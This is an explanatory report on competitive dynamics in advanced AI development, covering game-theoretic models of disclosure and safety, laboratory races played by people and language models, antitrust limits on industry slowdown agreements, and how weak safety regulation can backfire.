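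The next table applies the model to two developers with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capability.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety if *m* is 5 | Rival's safety if *m* is 5 | Disaster risk if *m* is 5 | Disaster risk if *m* is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 47% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 17% | 14% |

Mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress can raise or lower the risk. If one developer is ahead by 1 but both believe they are level, both choose a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%. Knowing the truth would lower it to 17%. If they are level but each believes it is ahead by 1, both choose 0.98 and the risk is 2%. Knowing the truth would raise it to 60%.

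Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states compete less when they find they are far apart. With an enmity of 1, however, only the leader becomes more careful. The developer that is behind takes more risks than it would if the two were level, but it seldom wins, so the race is still safer. It also can't drop out, because the model has no such option. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, better supports the idea that a laggard may hold back. In their model, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable.

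Whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is safer overall depends on decisiveness, *m*. With *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and private knowledge is safer above that. As luck becomes more important, developers that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful, because cutting safety gains them less. A developer that can't see its rival's capabilities adjusts its safety more slowly, because it never learns that one of them is effectively out of the race.

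Making capabilities public may do little harm even in a decisive race. With the same *µ* and enmity but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft, suggests how to judge whether an AI race is decisive. If progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, the developer with the most resources will probably win, and the race is decisive. If progress depends on finding an unknown algorithm, luck matters more. Nobody has measured how decisive the race is among today's companies. But their best models often score nearly the same on public tests, and in a decisive race, publicity does the most harm when competitors are close.

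Both versions of the paper also cover the case where the loser of the race can cause a disaster too. If both developers' safety counts equally and enmity is 1, two developers that know nothing about their capabilities choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's safety mattered, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This raises the risk in the first row of the earlier table from 50% to 75%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk also rises when capabilities are private or public.

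### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues draw evidence from the Cold War, arguing that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But overestimating the Soviet Union can't explain the build-up after 1961, which gave the United States more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

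The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 gave public proof of Soviet progress, and the American government reacted as the model predicts for close rivals. It gave new priority to its delayed satellite project and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases show how governments changed their pace, but offer little evidence about whether anyone cut safety.

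### What should companies disclose, and to whom?

If companies had to publish their capability results, rivals would learn who is ahead. Much of this information is already public, because companies advertise their models' test scores. Their unreleased models are harder to judge, and companies choose what to reveal about them. Kocourek, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that a firm gains from announcing a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't announced one and research is costly. A disclosure rule would therefore reveal results that companies now keep private.

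Such results could affect a company's safety commitments. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, it said it would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead, according to The Edge Singapore. News that a rival had caught up could therefore end a delay. A false rumour could do the same, but accurate disclosure would correct it.

Publishing safety methods reveals less about who is ahead, but the benefit depends on the method. If a new technique halves the speed a team loses by being careful, the effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model is the same as doubling *µ*. With an enmity of 1 and all capabilities known, the risk falls from 67% to 42%.

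Suppose a new filter halves the danger at every level of care without making care any less burdensome. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities would respond by giving up all their other precautions, and the risk would stay at 50%. If a rule kept those precautions in place, the filter would cut the risk to 25%. Publishing such a filter therefore works best alongside a minimum standard of care.

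Warnings about danger are hard to separate from news of progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped others fix the flaws, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. Ding has no proof that the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI has reported starting work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

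In Ding's model, a developer that finds a dangerous capability decides whether to warn the public, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning suggests that the developer is advanced. Advanced developers lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they are less likely to warn the public. In a numerical example, 18% of advanced developers with a dangerous finding issue a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

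Ding then lets developers warn defenders confidentially instead of publicly. A confidential warning reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3. But it doesn't alert the rival, who would otherwise speed up and raise that chance by 4 points. The share of dangerous findings that developers report, publicly or confidentially, rises to 31% for advanced developers and 33% for the others. The table adds compulsory reporting, using the same formulas.

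| Reporting rule | How often the rival speeds up after a public warning | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings possible | – | 3.60% |
| Voluntary, public only | 61% | 3.58% |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 8% | 3.44% |
| Compulsory and public | 100% | 3.80% |
| Compulsory and confidential | – | 3.20% |

Compulsory publication has the worst outcome because advanced developers can no longer stay silent. A warning becomes stronger evidence of progress, so the rival always speeds up after one. Paying developers to publish can backfire too. In the example, a large enough reward again leads the rival to speed up after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could warn.

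The ranking depends on the numbers. If a public warning lowered the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points instead of 3, compulsory publication would reduce the risk even though the rival sped up. Any compulsory rule might also lead companies to run fewer tests so they have less to report. Ding notes that if a developer's lead is too large to close, news of its progress discourages the rival instead.

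Anthropic has already given an outside evaluator, METR, private access to evidence about its progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that might help competitors go faster. The redactions protected its methods, but rivals could still learn from the published conclusion that Anthropic was speeding up.

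Anthropic also showed METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with private access can thus challenge a company's account without giving the company's research to competitors, though the public has to trust the outsider's judgement.

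### Knowing that a rival has stopped

The dangers of publicity are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms restrain themselves more easily if they quickly see a rival stop, because a firm can know that its rival has stopped without knowing how close the rival is. Seeing the rival stop lets the firm show restraint in return. The danger comes from learning that the race is nearly tied, because the firm then knows how much it could gain by cutting safety.

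The models also differ in how much developers can respond to each other. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, developers choose their safety level once, so they can't use what they know to reward a careful rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could help more where agreements are possible.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing is a harder case, because firms in it watch each other's capability itself, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. But hidden progress matters there because it breaks the agreed pace, which requires the two firms to stay level. The model also has no finish line, so a small cut in safety can't win a final prize.

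An evaluator could therefore tell rivals every month whether a company had kept to an agreed limit, and give details of the company's capabilities only to the regulator. Publishing each company's exact pace would reveal more, since anyone who knew where the companies started could work out the gap between them.

If a regulator published the gap between rivals only when it was wide, which is when the news makes a race safer, companies would soon learn that silence meant a close race. News of a wide gap may be more useful in private negotiations. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the lagging side gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap, so the negotiators would need to know it even if the public did not.

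## How do people and AI models play these races?

Most models of AI races assume that each developer works out which choice benefits it most and then makes it. Experiments can test whether real players do this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people play a short race for money. The game is based on evolutionary models, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. A month later, Domingos, Han and ten colleagues published results from language models playing the same game. Policy professionals have also acted out AI races, in exercises with far fewer controls.

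### The rules of the race

Each player runs a company developing a technology. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. In each round, the companies also divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a company that chooses Safe loses 1 point. Each company therefore earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

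The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Tied companies face the same danger, but a company that comes second always keeps its points.

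The table shows an invented race that ends after five rounds. Company B starts with Safe, then copies A's choice from the previous round.

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | Points for A | Points for B | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
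| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, including the prize. It chose Unsafe in three of five rounds, so with a maximum risk of 60%, its chance of a setback is 36%. Its expected payoff is 64% of 108.4, or about 69 points. B keeps its 6.6 points for certain.

If A had chosen Safe in the last round, the companies would have tied. Each would have had 57 points and a 24% chance of losing them, for an expected payoff of about 43. A chose Unsafe instead, which raised its own expected payoff to 69 and cut B's to 7.

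The prize is so large compared with the points for each round that a half-step lead is worth a large risk. If a company's rival always chooses Safe in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the company can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, with only a 10% chance of a setback. Its expected score is then about 99 points, compared with 59 if it always chooses Safe.

The companies in this game compete, but a setback harms only the company that took the risk. In Gan's model, a disaster caused by one developer ruins them all.

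### What people did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Participants received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5, with 100 points worth £2. Before the race, each chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, as a measure of their appetite for risk. During the race, they could see both companies' previous choices, progress and accumulated risk.

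The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. One was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They chose Unsafe in an average of 56% of rounds in both cases. At 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe expect 6.8 points each, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player would do better to lose on purpose by choosing Safe once and Unsafe from then on. The player would then stay half a step behind, avoid any setback and keep about 17 points in a nine-round race.

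After seeing these results, Domingos and Han added the version with a 10% maximum risk. People then chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation from the other two groups. But this group played later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other traits and allowing for the influence of paired players on each other. Increasing the maximum risk ninefold therefore had a modest effect at most.

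The second failed prediction was that people who took bigger gambles would choose Unsafe more often. Their choice of gamble predicted almost nothing about how they raced.

The rival's previous choice predicted a player's choice much better. If the rival chose Unsafe in one round, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next were about 2.4 times as high. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 70% of the time. Players also answered Safe with Safe, which somewhat supports the idea that one developer's restraint can encourage another's.

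Domingos and Han found this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. The type of analysis they had registered allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. In that analysis, the estimate for players whose own last choice was Safe is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. A computer-controlled rival that chose Safe or Unsafe at random would provide a better test of copying.

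The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead taking more risk.

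Domingos and Han attribute the risk-taking of players who are behind to a fear of falling behind, but the rules offer a simpler explanation. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who no longer expects to catch up has none to fear, and earns 1.4 points more each round from Unsafe than from Safe. In a real race, a careless developer in second place could still cause a disaster.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. A comparison group that faced the same risks without a rival could have helped measure that. The setting also limits what we can infer about companies and governments. Participants decided alone, within two minutes, and had a couple of pounds to lose. A company's board answers to investors and can ask its engineers for advice, and a government has to consider voters and allies. Participants also knew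 the exact chance of a setback, but no developer knows the exact chance of a real disaster.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the game to seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself. The next table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe and how often people did. The figures for people leave out the first round.

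| Player | Maximum risk of 10% | Maximum risk of 60% | Maximum risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe more often than people overall, but shifted more toward Safe as the risk rose. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk, even at 10%, where two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe.

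Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average implies that it also nearly always chose Safe at 60%. Two players who could agree on a strategy for their joint benefit would make the same choices, because joint Safe play gives a higher combined payoff once the maximum risk is above about 13%. This match doesn't prove that Opus 5 made that calculation.

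People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar records of the first five rounds and found 11 common patterns, all of which appeared among people. Three of these patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's records, and two covered all of Opus 5's.

A model can also match people's average while playing quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe in 54% of the first five rounds, close to the 56% for people. Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last choice carried 48% of the weight in predictions for people and 7% in predictions for GPT-5.4-nano.

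Claude Sonnet 5 looked most like people on this measure, at 51%. But when a model plays its own copy, the two may make the same choices without either responding to the other. Opus 5's figure was 43%, for example, but both copies were nearly always Unsafe at low risk and Safe at high risk, so the rival's last choice mostly reflected the level of risk. Races against a different model or a person would distinguish copying a rival's choices from making similar ones independently.

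It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The background story also affected its play, even when the rules were identical. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time with other stories.

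Instructions about character had a much larger effect. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, average rates stayed between 49% and 62%, whichever gamble they had chosen. Someone using language models to forecast how companies would race could therefore get almost any answer by changing the description of the executives.

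### Adding more companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. They ran ten races for each combination of model, number of companies and level of risk.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano's Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano's Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe much more often in these races than in the two-company races, where it averaged about 55%. But Pham and colleagues did not run matching two-company races alongside these, so the extra companies may not explain the difference.

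Adding companies also changes the payoffs. The companies still divide 4 points each round, and each still loses 1 for choosing Safe. If all choose Safe, each earns 1 point a round with two companies, nothing with four and −0.2 with five. The instructions get longer too, which might affect a language model. The results therefore can't test the prediction of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing the same resources among more firms makes a race more dangerous.

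The larger races show why the effect of a player's position is hard to measure. Without instructions about character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When told to be a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because Unsafe choices move a company forward faster, so the leaders are often the companies that were already taking more risks. The same problem affects the data on people, in which winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experimenter could test how being ahead changes behaviour by giving a randomly chosen player a head start.

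### Races with policy professionals

Exercises for policymakers include the kinds of people whose decisions the laboratory game leaves out, but they lack most of its controls. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams act for governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. The game is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so the patterns facilitators notice may partly reflect how they designed and ran it.

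Twelve former government officials, academics and AI researchers took part in one session in Paris. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China within about an hour. The moderator then announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The team's decision is some evidence of how such people act under pressure, but the moderator supplied the consequence, so it is little evidence of how China would respond.

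The research organisation RAND uses a more uniform format. Girven, who works there, describes 52 two-hour sessions held over a year, each built around one of nine crises involving AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions about a race. Participants advised the American president on a crisis, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold and asked for government support.

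The participants' advice depended on what they believed about the race. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would require the government to bypass its usual procedures.

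These differences fit the dispute over whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. But some participants may have judged the first-mover advantage to be large because they already wanted to compete with China. RAND could test this by telling some groups that the advantage would last and others that it would soon fade. Even then, the exercise would cover only one side of the race, because China's moves are scripted.

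## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Suppose two phone makers agree to delay next year's models. Each saves the cost of developing a better phone, and neither loses customers, because its rival has nothing newer to sell. Customers keep paying for old phones. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists to stop such agreements.

A joint slowdown in AI would work for the same reason a cartel does. In Gan's model, a common rule works because no developer loses ground by waiting. AI companies say their delay would protect the public from a disaster, but courts may not accept that as a defence.

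### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It doesn't apply to a company that decides by itself to slow down, even if its rivals later do the same.

Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Other agreements are illegal "per se", whatever reasons the companies give. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are a standard example. A court could put an AI pause in that category, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

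The Supreme Court doesn't automatically condemn every limit on output. In 1984 it weighed a college sports association's reasons for limiting televised football games, because a league can't exist without some agreements between its teams, but it still ruled against the association. AI companies would struggle even to argue that their product requires agreements between competitors, since they already sell models without agreeing on a pace.

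Safety might not count as a benefit under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored AI pause more leniently, because a disaster would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale.

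Few companies would want to test in court whether an agreement to slow down is lawful. Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. If a court found that a slowdown had cost customers $200 million, the companies would owe $600 million, and the customers could collect all of it from any one of them.

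This threat can turn the assurance game described earlier into a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each developer gets 4 if both are careful, and 3 if it cuts safety while its rival is careful. Suppose the two trust each other only if they sign an agreement, and each expects to lose 1.5 to legal claims if it keeps the agreement but nothing if it breaks it. Joint care is then worth only 2.5 to each, so a developer does better by cutting safety even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

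### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit technical development, a description that closely fits an agreement to limit AI capabilities. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the authorities don't have to prove that it had harmful effects.

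The same article exempts an agreement that meets all of four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that isn't indispensable to that benefit.
- It leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

Companies could argue that safer AI is a form of technical progress. They would find it harder to show that a pause was indispensable if a milder measure, such as better monitoring, would be enough. A pause that covered every leading developer might also fail the last condition, that the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition, though they could reply that they still compete on price and service.

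An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so it has no waiver to grant. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions for an exemption, and they risk a fine if they are wrong.

### From shared research to a shared limit

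The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. The table shows roughly where three examples fall, though the details could change any of these placements.

| What the companies do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety research, such as a way to detect lying by a model | Low risk under the rule of reason, if they don't also share prices or release plans | Usually lawful within the same limits |
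| Agree on common tests | Low risk if each company decides alone what to do about the results | Usually lawful if the tests are open to all and voluntary |
| Agree on a release date or a limit on capability | High risk, possibly illegal automatically | High risk, and the companies would have to prove that they meet the four conditions |

A shared test becomes legally riskier if failing it leads to a delay. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that shows a dangerous capability. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

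Companies face the least legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, and the most if they formally agree to pause. Felstead places a third arrangement between these, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The companies make no direct promises to one another, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products.

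A pause is more likely to last if companies commit to it, notify one another, allow checks and punish cheating. Felstead points out that the same steps would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

American companies already cooperate on less sensitive matters. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. But according to Just Security, the forum doesn't include SpaceXAI or any startup, and fear of antitrust law still limits cooperation against such copying.

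### The request for protection

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Constantin, Amodei wanted a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would have to permit these discussions but wouldn't have to take part. Law360, however, says that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

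Permission to talk would help companies design tests and share research, but it wouldn't necessarily let them agree to limit the rate of progress, which Amodei also proposed. Two efforts in Congress were similarly narrow. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would protect AI companies when they share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill.

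Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI had not waited for Congress, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under Section 1. Their complaint alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Stan notes that the complaint contains no internal documents and doesn't allege that the companies' fears are fake.

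Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of an agreement on any particular limit. The companies also released several powerful models in the following two months, which makes it harder to show that customers lost anything. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make executives more guarded. In an assurance game, a company needs to hear that its rivals are willing to be careful, and this complaint cites such statements as evidence.

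### Guidance or an exemption?

Some lawyers think the companies need no new protection. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption. The most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be enough.

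Such guidance could be a business review letter from the Department of Justice or an advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Companies describe what they plan to do, and the agency tells them whether it would object. One of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance because an agency can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. The same expert worried that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh many other social goals too.

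Just Security says that companies often wait months for agency guidance, which is too slow for an urgent danger. This guidance also doesn't stop customers from suing, and customers brought September's case.

An exemption passed by Congress could block private lawsuits as well. An essay in Lawfare suggests modelling one on the existing exemption for companies that share cybersecurity information. That model suits warnings about dangerous capabilities better than it suits a pause, because a company that receives a warning can still decide what to sell.

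The main objection to an exemption is that it could protect a cartel. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Companies with permission to discuss the pace of development could also discuss prices, or choose a pace that suits their budgets better than the public interest.

Competitors could also agree to be less safe. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could similarly use safety talks to agree on how little testing is enough. An antitrust exemption would be harder to abuse in this way if it covered only agreements that set a minimum level of safety, and an official attended the talks and published the terms.

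### What the authorities have answered

No authority has granted the companies' request. In February 2026, the FTC and the Department of Justice opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead reports that several respondents asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI companies. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, submitted a more general argument that cooperation can strengthen competition in AI. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance.

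Officials' informal signals have been mostly discouraging. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted to make sure that AI companies didn't break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Ryan Baasch, a White House official, had praised the rivalry that a slowdown would limit, calling it "a blessing" that AI companies' models keep overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

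Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time, because the regulations could keep out competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His remarks, and the administration's later accusation of "moat-digging", suggest that an antitrust waiver is unlikely soon, but they don't settle whether a particular agreement would be legal.

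### Slowing down without a private agreement

Felstead argues that if a law required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified capability threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. American law also lets companies lobby together for such a rule, even if it would reduce competition. Former FTC chair Lina Khan also wants Congress to act, but her reason is that self-regulation by big technology companies is "a proven failure", as she says in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

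*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) uses a simple model to show how a public rule could replace an agreement between competitors. In the model, two firms release their AI systems too early because whoever is first gets more of the market. A minimum standard of quality, which in this model also means safety, can make both wait until the best date for society without either promising the other anything. However, the regulator has to know where to set the standard, and setting it too high causes needless delay.

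A government can also bring companies together before it writes a rule. According to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear*, five companies are helping to design the thresholds that determine which models the American government examines before release. The companies know the technology, but they may choose thresholds that suit themselves, and an official's presence doesn't make a private deal between them legal. The process is safer if the companies give evidence and the government alone sets the thresholds.

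| Approach | Objection it meets | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each company sets its own pace and watches its rivals | There is no agreement to challenge | Rivals may not follow |
| Each company hires the same auditor separately | Rivals don't bargain with one another | One company's failed test can still delay the others |
| An agency reviews a specific plan in advance | Companies can't choose the terms in secret | Reviews are slow and customers can still sue |
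| The government convenes companies, then sets the limit | Companies don't control the final decision | Large companies may have too much influence |
| A law sets a limit that each company must follow | Obeying it isn't a conspiracy, and companies can't opt out | The limit may favour established companies |

The first approach is how Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace, and it depends on each company being able to see what the others do.

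An antitrust exemption would let companies agree to slow down, but it wouldn't force any company to join. In a prisoner's dilemma, the exemption would also have to let them punish one another for cheating. A law requiring a slowdown can impose penalties directly and cover companies that would have refused to sign an agreement.

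## When does regulation make a race worse?

A safety law can do harm if it binds the wrong company or slows a race that needed no rule. Two groups of researchers have modelled these failures. In one model, a weak safety rule lets a developer leave the safety work to another company. In the other, a rule makes developers careful when they would have earned more by taking the risk.

### Leaving safety to the next company

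Many AI products are built by at least two companies. For example, a medical software company may adapt a large developer's general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, call the company that adapts the model a specialist. In their economic model, the developer first decides how safe to make its general-purpose model, and the specialist then decides how much safety to add. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company. If either company declines to take part, there is no product and both earn nothing.

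Suppose each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally. Adding *x* points costs a company *x*²/100 million dollars, so each point costs more than the last. Without a rule, each company adds 25 points, because the next one would cost it more than its half-million-dollar share. The product ends up with 50 points, and each company keeps $18.75 million after costs.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 40 points of safety, when the product already has 50. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist will add all 40 points itself. This costs the specialist $16 million, which is less than its $20 million half of the revenue. The developer also receives $20 million and spends nothing, so it earns more than before, while final safety falls from 50 points to 40.

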